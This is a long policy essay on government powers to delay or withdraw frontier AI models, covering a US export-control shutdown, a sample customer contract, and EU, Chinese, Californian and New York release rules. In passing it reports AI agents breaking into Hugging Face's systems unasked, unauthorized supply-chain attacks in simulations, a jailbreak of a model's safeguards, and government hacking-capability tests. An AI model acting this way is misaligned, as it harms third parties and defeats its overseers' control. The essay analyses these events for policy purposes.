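Cautious legal advice can also do harm. After Hegseth's post in February, several law firms suggested in alerts that defense contractors might do best to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic. The government later admitted that the ban on dealing with Anthropic had no statutory basis. By then, according to the record before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, many contractors were looking for ways to stop using Claude. A lawyer advising one contractor had little reason to recommend waiting for a court ruling, but the lawyers' combined advice helped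 an unlawful order take effect.

### A sample contract

Suppose a firm in San Jose makes software for lawyers. It has 40 employees in California and eight developers in Toronto, and it pays a provider $30,000 on the first of each month for access to the provider's newest model. The following contract terms are invented, and a real provider might reject some of them.

1. **Compliance with law.** Both sides follow export law. The firm gives the provider a list of users who are foreign persons or work abroad. If an order covers only some users, the provider keeps the model on for the rest.
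2. **Suspension.** The provider may suspend the model when a government order requires it, but only as far and as long as the order does. It may also suspend at an official's request, in which case the firm can leave without penalty.
3. **Refunds.** The provider refunds the fee for every day of a suspension, whatever the cause.
4. **Substitute models.** Within 24 hours, the provider offers its best unaffected model at that model's usual price. The firm can leave if the substitute scores less than 90 percent of the original on a test that both sides have agreed on.
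5. **Notice.** The provider tells the firm about an order within two hours, unless the law forbids it. It gives 90 days' notice before retiring a model for commercial reasons and 14 days' notice of changes to safeguards, except in emergencies.

Suppose the provider receives a letter like Anthropic's at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, takes the model offline by 10 p.m., and restores it on July 1.

Under the first term, the eight developers in Toronto lose access and most of the staff in California should keep it. Because the provider faces criminal penalties if the list is wrong, it would probably demand proof of each person's status and compensation for any mistake. The list also doesn't cover the lawyers who use the firm's software, some of whom are foreign persons. Unless the firm has checked them too, it can't use the model in its product, though its employees can still use the model themselves.

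The second term matters because officials may make a request before issuing an order, as they did with Anthropic, or without issuing one at all, as they did with OpenAI. If a contract excuses a provider only when the law requires a suspension, cooperating with such a request could be a breach. Providers will want the freedom to cooperate, and customers can reasonably ask for the right to end the contract in return.

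The firm loses 18 of June's 30 days, from June 13 to June 30, and gets an $18,000 refund. If it also lost a client worth $200,000 a year, the refund would not cover that loss, and few providers would accept liability for it.

Suppose the agreed test for the substitute consists of 200 old drafting jobs, and the newest model does 180 of them properly while the older one does 165. The older model scores about 92 percent of the original, so the firm has to stay in the contract but pays the lower price. The firm would also be wise to have a competitor's model ready. That would have worked in June, when the order covered only one developer, but it would help less against a general rule on frontier models. An open-weight model on the firm's own machines is the safest backup because no provider can switch it off, though it may be noticeably worse at the work.

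With two hours' notice, the firm hears by 7:21 p.m. and has at most about two hours and 40 minutes before the model goes offline. That is enough time to switch to a backup it has already tested, but not to find a new one.

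## Release rules in the EU, China and US states

An American lab that launches a frontier model worldwide has to follow other governments' rules as well as US federal ones. The EU, China and California already attach legal duties to a launch, and New York will do so from January 2027. The laws differ most in how much power they give officials. Some only require a company to publish certain facts about its model. Others require it to file those facts with an authority, and a few of these let the authority block the release.

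### What the EU requires of developers

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has covered general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT since August 2, 2025. A year later, the AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce this part of the act by investigating and fining developers.

The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the possibility of large-scale harm. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Biden administration's rule on model weights. The Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold based on its capabilities.

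*Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Suppose a lab plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations, spread evenly over 90 days. The model will pass the threshold on the third day, but the lab knows this when it plans the run, so its two weeks probably start before training does. The Commission would then hear about the model months before the public.

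The lab can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the classification stands. Either way, the lab doesn't have to wait for permission to launch.

All developers of general-purpose models have to prepare four things, listed in the Commission's *Article 53*:

- a technical file on how they trained and tested the model, which the AI Office can ask to see;
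- information for companies that build products on the model;
- a policy for complying with copyright law;
- a public summary of the training material.

If the model has systemic risk, *Article 55* also requires its provider to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and test the model, including by attacking its safeguards. The risks include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control over the model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

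Developers of open models don't have to prepare the technical file or the information for other companies unless the model poses systemic risk. A lab that posts the weights of a frontier model therefore has the same duties as one that keeps them secret. The American framework, as described in August, excluded open-weight models.

The voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the act, sets a deadline for the risk assessment that these articles lack. Its signatories must submit a Safety and Security Model Report before release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says they must also repeat the risk assessment before a significant update.

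Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still obey the act and convince the Commission by other means that it complies.

### Keeping a model off the EU market

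The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the EU's AI Act, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. It did not delay the powers over general-purpose models, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) points out.

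Under the Commission's *Article 93*, officials may "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Although this is called a request, a developer that ignores it can be fined. The Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

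The European Commission can also issue an urgent order to keep a model from reaching the market, under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects, and a prima facie finding (one based on a first look at the evidence) that the developer has broken the act.

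This is the closest European equivalent of Lutnick's June letter. But Lutnick only had to find a risk, while the Commission would have had to name a duty that Anthropic had breached in order to stop Fable 5. Amazon's jailbreak would not have proved a breach by itself, since the act doesn't require unbreakable safeguards. However, the duty to reduce systemic risk is broad enough that a determined official could probably have built a case on it. Anthropic might have replied that the Commission had exceeded its authority, because the articles behind the July regulation mostly authorize rules of procedure.

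Developers have better protection against fines than against urgent orders. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings, give it at least 21 days to respond in writing and let it see the evidence. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The provision on urgent orders doesn't mention a hearing beforehand, though companies can challenge binding Commission decisions in the EU courts.

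The Commission can also demand a model's weights, its source code and every kind of access that the developer's own employees have, and it can make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. American reviewers may get similar access, but only if the lab agrees.

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers. On September 11, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems, a Commission spokesperson said that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as quoted in KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

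In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents. Lawyers disagree about whether the act applies to these incidents, but Article 55 does cover risks that arise during development, which helps the Commission.

By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to move from information requests to evaluations, fines and market removal.

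Staffing may be one reason for the slow start. Soares reported that the AI Office had 145 employees in July, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had asked for 38 more.

### China's filing system

China is stricter about launches. Before a company opens a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilize people, it must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, this covers nearly every public chatbot.

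The company files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the provincial office, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*. A startup that fine-tunes Alibaba's open Qwen model and runs it on its own servers has to make both filings. A shop that adds a chatbot to its website by connecting to a model that has already been filed only has to register the application, which is simpler.

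The Chinese assessment mainly tests what a model says, so a model could pass and still be very good at breaking into banks' computer systems. In 2024, a Chinese standards committee published guidance telling companies to write at least 2,000 test questions, covering dangers such as discrimination and content that violates "core socialist values". The model should refuse at least 95 percent of the questions in a set it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent in a set it ought to answer. A company can measure these refusal rates before it applies, whereas an American lab can't see the threshold for a covered frontier model.

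The CAC calls the procedure a filing, but a company can't lawfully open the service until the filing is complete, so officials can in effect refuse a launch by withholding the filing number. Companies must also display the number in the product. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) adds that the CAC can fine, suspend or blacklist a provider.

By February 28, 2026, companies had filed 796 generative AI services and registered 481 applications in China, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. By June 30 the totals were 988 and 598, according to *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, a guide by the consultancy AppInChina. Most of the 988 services are not frontier models, and many are probably adaptations of other developers' models.

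In February, filing in Beijing took an average of two months, after officials began guiding companies individually, according to *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). A company that wanted to release a new model every few weeks would have to overlap its filings, unless officials let a new version use an earlier version's filing number.

### Beijing's limits on foreign access

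China's filing rules protect the public in mainland China. In 2026 Chinese officials also met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The article appeared on July 8, a week after Fable 5 came back, and links the talks partly to concern about American models such as Mythos.

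On July 17, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries must encourage open source. He had also called for AI to stay secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concluded in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two, though some listeners thought the speech had settled the matter.

In October, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models and AI agents. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. The controls would apply when a company transfers the technology, licenses it or runs it on servers abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

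Beijing's proposal thus does not treat access to a model as an export, which was also BIS's position until June. If a user in Toronto sent a question to DeepSeek's website, China's export controls would not apply. Lutnick's order treated the same act as an export when the model was American.

China would be stricter than the United States about weights, which American export law doesn't cover once a developer has published them. On October 22 the same account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, so the Chinese government evidently expects developers to notify it before an open release.

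### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the most obligations.

Such a company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, which include a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. By the time it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an existing one, it must also publish a transparency report. The report covers the model's intended uses, a summary of the risk assessments and their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

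The company must also report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. It must regularly send the office summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework.

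California's SB 53 does not give state officials the power to stop a launch. Anthropic had to have its report on Fable 5 ready by the model's release in June, but no official had to read it first. Amazon's jailbreak would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident, because the law's definition mostly requires actual harm, except in certain cases where a model deceives its developer.

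New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

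Removing the ban changed the act more than any adjustment to the fines could have. Under the ban, a company would have had to judge whether its model was too dangerous to release, and the attorney general could have sued if it judged wrongly. New York, like California, now mostly requires companies to explain their precautions and follow them.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

The federal government has tried to get rid of such laws. A budget bill included a moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, President Trump used an executive order to tell the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. He also told agencies to consider withholding some grants from states with such laws, and asked his advisers to draft a bill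 that would override state AI laws.

An executive order can't cancel a state law. Until Congress overrides SB 53 or a court blocks it, the state can fine a lab that skips the transparency report the law requires. Graylin and Rosenwasser listed the law as still in force in July 2026.

The December order did not stop other states either. Illinois legislators passed a bill in May 2026 that requires incident reports, and the governor signed an AI safety law in July, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest by the Chinese law firm 植德律师事务所. An override may now be harder to pass because Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. According to voter surveys cited in Uuk's newsletter, concerns about AI and data centers contributed to their win.

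The table applies the six elements of a regulated release to these laws.

| Element | EU | China | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE, from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^25 operations, or designation | Opening a public service that could influence opinion | A new or substantially changed model above 10^26 operations | Similar to California |
| Duty to notify | Within two weeks of passing the threshold | Filing before the service opens | Public report by release; incidents to the state | Public safety framework; incidents to the state |
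| Review standard | Systemic risk, which the developer assesses first | Mostly the model's answers and training data | The developer's own framework | The developer's own framework |
| Power to refuse | Urgent orders before launch; withdrawal or recall later | Yes, by withholding the filing | No | No |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover | Fines, suspension or blacklisting | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
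| Appeal | EU courts | Ordinary administrative review | The state must prove its case in court | The state must prove its case in court |

China and the EU both have all six elements on paper. The EU lets a model launch unless officials intervene, while China requires officials to finish their review before a service can launch.

### Allied governments and foreign customers after June

When Anthropic switched off its models in June, users in allied countries lost access along with everyone else. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, warned that this would strengthen countries' push for "AI sovereignty", meaning models they control themselves.

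The firmest steps it describes probably had other causes. The Commission had just announced a European Technological Sovereignty Package, which includes a proposed law to expand the EU's computing infrastructure. The Commission can't have prepared the package in the few days after June 12. In Britain, a group of companies that includes BAE Systems and Thales UK said they would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". That was an industry decision, and the model still has to be trained.

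Several national projects began before the shutdown. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, in February, and Singapore's national program was already building on Qwen. These governments wanted alternatives before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, but his letter gave them a better argument for the expense.

According to RUSI, European leaders met Trump, Amodei and other AI executives at the G7 summit that week but did not discuss the order. This was surprisingly mild, given that their citizens had just lost access to a product overnight. By November the EU was pressing for a global agreement on AI through the G7, the G20 and the UN, but its officials worried more about unsafe models and incidents like the one at Hugging Face than about losing access.

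Competitors reacted faster. The Chinese lab Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Qwen. The Japanese lab Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say that all three announcements were responses to the order. Sakana's slogan is good evidence of this in its case. Z.ai could not have trained GLM-5.2 in a day, so the order can at most have affected the model's release date and advertising.

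The evidence that customers left is weaker. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite OpenRouter, which routes developers' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June, and low prices explain it at least as well as fear of export controls.

Even Palantir, an American defense contractor, advised customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". In 2025 Microsoft promised Europeans that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and customers that stay with a hosted American model could ask for a similar promise. It would have given them little protection in June, because Lutnick's letter took effect at once and judges can review few of the government's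 reasons for an export control.

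## Arguments for and against regulating model launches

In June 2026 US officials delayed one model launch and reversed another, with no statute that told them when to do either. The case for writing such a statute rests on four premises:

1. Some models can cause serious harm on a large scale.
2. Tests before release can detect this.
3. Developers have reasons to launch too early.
4. A government power to delay launches would reduce the harm at an acceptable cost.

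The evidence that models can do serious harm has become much stronger since June. It is less certain that a power to delay launches would help.

### How dangerous the models are

The best recent evidence comes from Zero Energy, the hardest of the simulated company networks that the UK's AI Security Institute has built to test how well AI models can hack. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the generation of models that officials delayed in June, never succeeded.

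*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the institute's staff designed the network against likely threats, reviewed its security and did not deliberately leave a way in, so the models had to find their own. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. This result is unlikely to be luck, since a model that succeeded half the time would win all 12 attempts in only about one of every 4,000 such tests.

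In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The AI Security Institute found that it completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and finished 22 of the 32 steps on average. Eight months earlier, the best model had struggled with a much easier test.

The December test was still easier than a real attack in three ways. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The results therefore show what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the weights, or what a customer could do after getting past all the safeguards, but not what an ordinary subscriber could do to a company whose security staff are watching.

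Tests on real products support the same conclusion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, measured how often models could find and exploit unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

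These are all measures of ability, and a model that can break into a network may never harm anyone. But in July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, without being asked. There is less evidence about other dangers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has unusually good information, predicts that biological risks will follow soon.

One objection is that stopping a dangerous model achieves little if a rival offers the same abilities. This was a good objection to the June order, because Commerce restricted only Anthropic. The UK institute had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at cyberattacks as Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The objection is much weaker against a rule that covers every developer.

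Open-weight models are a harder problem, because nobody can withdraw them and many come from China. Using test data up to February 2026, the AI Security Institute found that they were closer to the frontier than in 2025, when they lagged by 6 to 10 months. It warned that open-weight models might not repeat the more recent jumps in ability. In October the research group Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at 6 to 7 months. If that holds, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra around March or April 2027 and remove its safeguards.

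So a rule on American launches can only provide extra time, probably less than a year. Even a few months could be valuable if companies use them to repair their systems. Similarly, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says organizations must reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

### What tests can detect

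Developers and governments can measure a model's abilities fairly well before release. After testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote before the model's release that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities and that it had stepped up testing of its safeguards. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. An official who read those results would have had enough warning to ask for a delay.

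Such tests have to cover every frontier model, including those not built for hacking, because a model trained to fix software may also become able to attack it. The UK institute believes that cyber abilities increasingly appear as a by-product of better programming skills and greater autonomy.

Safeguards are much harder to assess, as Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 showed. A model could pass a government review and its safeguards could still fail a month later, so critics can fairly question what the review would add.

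Reviewers can test what a model does without its safeguards and how quickly the developer notices and stops an attack, even though they can't establish that nobody will ever get past the safeguards. If the developer is about to publish the weights, reviewers should assume that somebody will remove the safeguards on the first day. Safeguards may also fail after launch, which is a reason for any law to cover withdrawing a model as well as launching it.

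Tests can take longer than a launch schedule allows. On September 28, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Customers had already been using the model for weeks. The institute published its Zero Energy results almost three months after the model came out, although it may have shared them with OpenAI earlier.

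### Why a developer might launch too early

A developer keeps the revenue from an early launch, while most of the damage from a misused model falls on other people. If a criminal uses a new model to shut down a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer, and the developer may never hear of it. Competition adds to the pressure to launch early. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued together at the World Economic Forum that American labs could not slow down because China would not.

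Developers sometimes hold models back. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public in April, and OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. These decisions are evidence against the idea that labs will release anything that sells. But each depended on the judgment of one company, which could decide differently if it were short of money or losing customers.

GPT-6 Astra is a better test of the premise. OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the highest level of danger in the company's own rules, and it launched the model after strengthening the safeguards. That may have been the right decision, and the UK results can't show whether it was, because the institute tested the model without those safeguards. But the decision could affect hospitals and power grids that OpenAI does not run, and no public official was legally required to review it.

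The companies' interests also affect what they say about regulation. When Amodei called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The criticism has some merit, since a large lab can afford mandatory tests more easily than a new competitor can, and Anthropic markets itself partly on safety. But the power he proposed would apply to Anthropic's own models.

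Opponents also have interests at stake. A company that publishes its model's weights has more to lose from review before launch than one that hosts its model, because it can't offer to fix problems later. Testing firms such as Irregular would gain customers from a law that required outside tests. These interests are a reason to look closely at where a proposal sets its thresholds and who pays the testers, though they don't make anyone's argument wrong.

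A more serious objection is that harm can begin before launch. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a company's own work with its models, and the UK institute has reported unauthorized behavior by an AI agent during one of its routine cyber tests. A rule that applies only at launch does not cover such incidents. Delaying a launch may even add to the risk, because the developer can keep using the model internally, perhaps to build the next one.

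This objection succeeds against a law that covers only launches, but not against regulation in general, because a law can also require developers to contain models during development and report incidents. After the break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add containment rules to a House bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

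### What a delay would cost

Defenders need the same abilities as attackers. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's network can help the hospital repair them, so delaying its release also keeps it from people who would use it well. Early access for trusted partners solves this problem for those partners. A bank will probably be included, but a small clinic or a volunteer who maintains widely used software probably won't.

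Suppose a lab finishes a model on January 1, and an equally capable open-weight model will appear on July 1. If the government gets the first 30 days and trusted partners get the next two months, the public gets the model around April 1. A bank that is a trusted partner has about five months to repair its systems before attackers can download the open-weight model and run it without safeguards. A clinic that isn't a partner has three months, instead of the six it would have had with an immediate launch. The delay also prevents the public from misusing the hosted version before April. It may be worthwhile for an exceptionally capable model, but not for every routine update.

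Regulating launches hurts competitiveness with China less than opponents often suggest, because delaying a launch does not stop research. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the UK institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber task a frontier model can handle with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a lab that stopped all work for 30 days would fall behind by about 16 percent. A lab that only postpones a launch keeps working, but loses a month of revenue and user feedback.

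China also reviews public chatbots before they launch. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as proof that such review can coexist with a fast-moving industry. Their argument has some merit, although Chinese officials mostly check the content of a model's answers. They also note that Beijing discouraged its labs from buying Nvidia's H200 chips, which are better than the domestic ones, and conclude that China is not in an all-out race. This conclusion is less convincing, because a government that expected a long race might make the same choice to build up its own chip industry.

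American companies have more reason to fear losing foreign customers. Those customers can plan around a published 30-day review, but an order that arrives without warning on a Friday evening gives them a reason to download a Chinese model and keep using it.

Regulation usually favors large firms because they can spread the cost of lawyers and testers over more sales. Congress can limit this advantage by exempting companies below a certain revenue, but a startup with wealthy investors and no product could then train a frontier model and be exempt.

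Political favoritism is the most serious risk, and the events of June make it hard to dismiss. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was fighting Anthropic in court, publicly celebrated the order. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical in which officials accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and reject the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has shown that such favoritism occurred, but under unpublished rules, people outside the process would not know if it had.

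Favoritism would be harder if the government had to publish its standard, decide by a deadline, give written reasons and allow a quick appeal to a judge. It could still keep its test questions secret so that labs can't train models to pass them. Samuel Hammond, an AI policy analyst, suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA) build a private test and let anyone submit a model to it.

However, refusing to pass a law would not remove the danger, because officials can already use the export letter. A new law could even make things worse if it created a careful procedure but still let officials use the letter when they found the procedure inconvenient. The Center for American Progress has therefore proposed what is probably the most important safeguard so far: disclosure and court review for any restriction on a model, whatever legal authority the government uses.

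Overall, the argument supports letting the government delay the release of models with unusually large jumps in ability and the publication of dangerous weights. The power would apply to all developers, and delays would last weeks rather than months. The argument does not support requiring government approval for every new model.

### Whether export control is the right instrument

The advantages of export control are that it is already law, with penalties that companies fear, and that officials can use it within hours. If the government learned that a lab was about to send a dangerous model's weights to a front company for a foreign army, a letter from the Commerce Department would be the right response.

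Export controls are poorly suited to the dangers of a public launch because they sort people by nationality. Under the June letter, an American citizen running a ransomware gang in Ohio could lawfully have used Fable 5 if the model had stayed online, while a British government employee testing its safeguards could not. Most people who might use a model to attack a hospital don't work for a foreign army, and some are American citizens.

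The order stopped Americans from misusing the models only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. If AI companies learn to check nationality, the next order of this kind will not stop American criminals from using the models.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also object that the order locked most of the labs' own engineers out of their models, since up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born. This overstates the problem, because many of those engineers are citizens or have green cards.

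Opponents also argue that three years of chip controls failed to give the United States a durable lead and may have pushed China to build cheaper systems. Chinese labs might have caught up anyway, so this history is weak evidence of what the controls caused. But controls on model access are likely to work less well than chip controls, because advanced chips are very hard to make, whereas a foreign customer who loses access to an American model can switch to another model the same day.

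Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* calls the June episode a recall in its title, which suggests a better approach for the law. When a carmaker recalls a car with faulty brakes, the recall covers every owner. A statute about dangerous models could likewise be based on what is wrong with the product, regardless of where the customer was born. Export controls would still cover the cases they suit, such as weights going abroad and users who work for foreign militaries. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein similarly wrote that Congress would have to set meaningful standards and a defined process if Washington wants to switch models on and off.

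### Amodei's proposal

Amodei published his essay on June 10, the day after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and two days before the letter. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to airplanes, which need a regulator's approval before they carry passengers. He proposes that:

- a qualified third party test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three;
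- the government be able to block or reverse a release if those tests show unacceptable risk;
- the law confine that power to the four dangers and protect companies from favoritism and arbitrary decisions;
- developers protect their weights and promptly report safety incidents.

The tester could be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic also published a more detailed framework, aimed mainly at the federal government.

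Amodei previously favored lighter regulation. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have created paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures. He now thinks Mythos has made the risks definite enough for binding rules. This is a reasonable explanation for a company's change of position, but it is more persuasive for cyberattacks than for the other three dangers.

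His comparison with airplanes is weakest on the safety standard a model would have to meet. Engineers can estimate how often an airplane part will fail, but there is no agreed measure of how safe a language model is. An approved airplane also keeps the same design for years, while labs release new models every few weeks. Whether a model passes would depend on what "unacceptable" means. If it meant that nobody could ever get past the safeguards, no frontier model would pass, as Anthropic complained two days later. If it meant that a model must not add much to what attackers can already do, Fable 5 might well have passed, because many other models could reproduce Amazon's findings.

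Amodei's essay also omits the details that would have mattered most to Anthropic on June 12: how long the government could block a model, what penalty a developer would face and which court would hear its appeal.

### The Great American AI Act draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote a more modest plan, a discussion draft titled *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations by companies with more than $50 million in annual revenue. Its rules on transparency reports, incident reports and published safety frameworks closely follow California's.

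The main addition is audits. CAISI would license private auditors, who would have to be independent of the AI industry. Each developer with more than $500 million in revenue would hire one within a year and have its safety practices audited every six months. The auditor would judge whether the expected benefits of the company's models outweigh their catastrophic risks. This standard is sensible in principle, but two honest auditors could easily disagree about how to apply it.

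If an auditor learns on March 1 that a model has developed a dangerous new ability, it has seven days to report this to CAISI. The developer then has seven days to respond, and the auditor must give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. Within 21 days of the auditor's report, so by March 29 at the latest, the developer must describe what action it has taken, "if any." The procedure does not require the developer to stop selling the model.

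CAISI could demand extra audits, discipline auditors and refer a case to the attorney general, but the draft doesn't list blocking a launch among its duties. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each day a developer violates the transparency rules, and an injunction to make it comply. A judge might order a lab to delay a launch until it had published its report. The audits happen at set intervals, so all four models Google released in seven weeks last autumn could have come out between two audits.

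The draft addresses harm before launch better than most proposals because it would require large developers to manage the risks of models they use internally. It also treats a failure of a model's safeguards as a reportable incident, so Amazon's jailbreak would probably have counted, though it would not have under California's law.

However, its definition of catastrophic risk has a gap. It covers help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention". It might therefore exclude a cyberattack that a criminal planned with a model and directed at each step, which is the kind of misuse officials feared in June.

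Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override state rules for three years, and that a safety group thought it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The transparency rules would also expire after three years. An expiry date is sensible for a technology that changes this fast, but the country would lose the rules if Congress didn't renew them.

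### Voluntary review and no special regime

The government could also keep the current review voluntary and publish its rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, points out that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, act as outside assessors. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, so a power company could find out whether it qualified.

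This would remove much of the secrecy at little cost, since the centers already have secure buildings and technical staff. They don't depend on money from AI developers, but several work under contract for the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. Those centers would be more independent of Anthropic than of the NSA, whose decisions they would check.

Safety advocates think any voluntary system is too weak. A developer inclined to cut corners is also the one most likely to skip the review, and Trump's order covers only cyber abilities. Trahan has said the companies building these models "should not be operating on the honor system".

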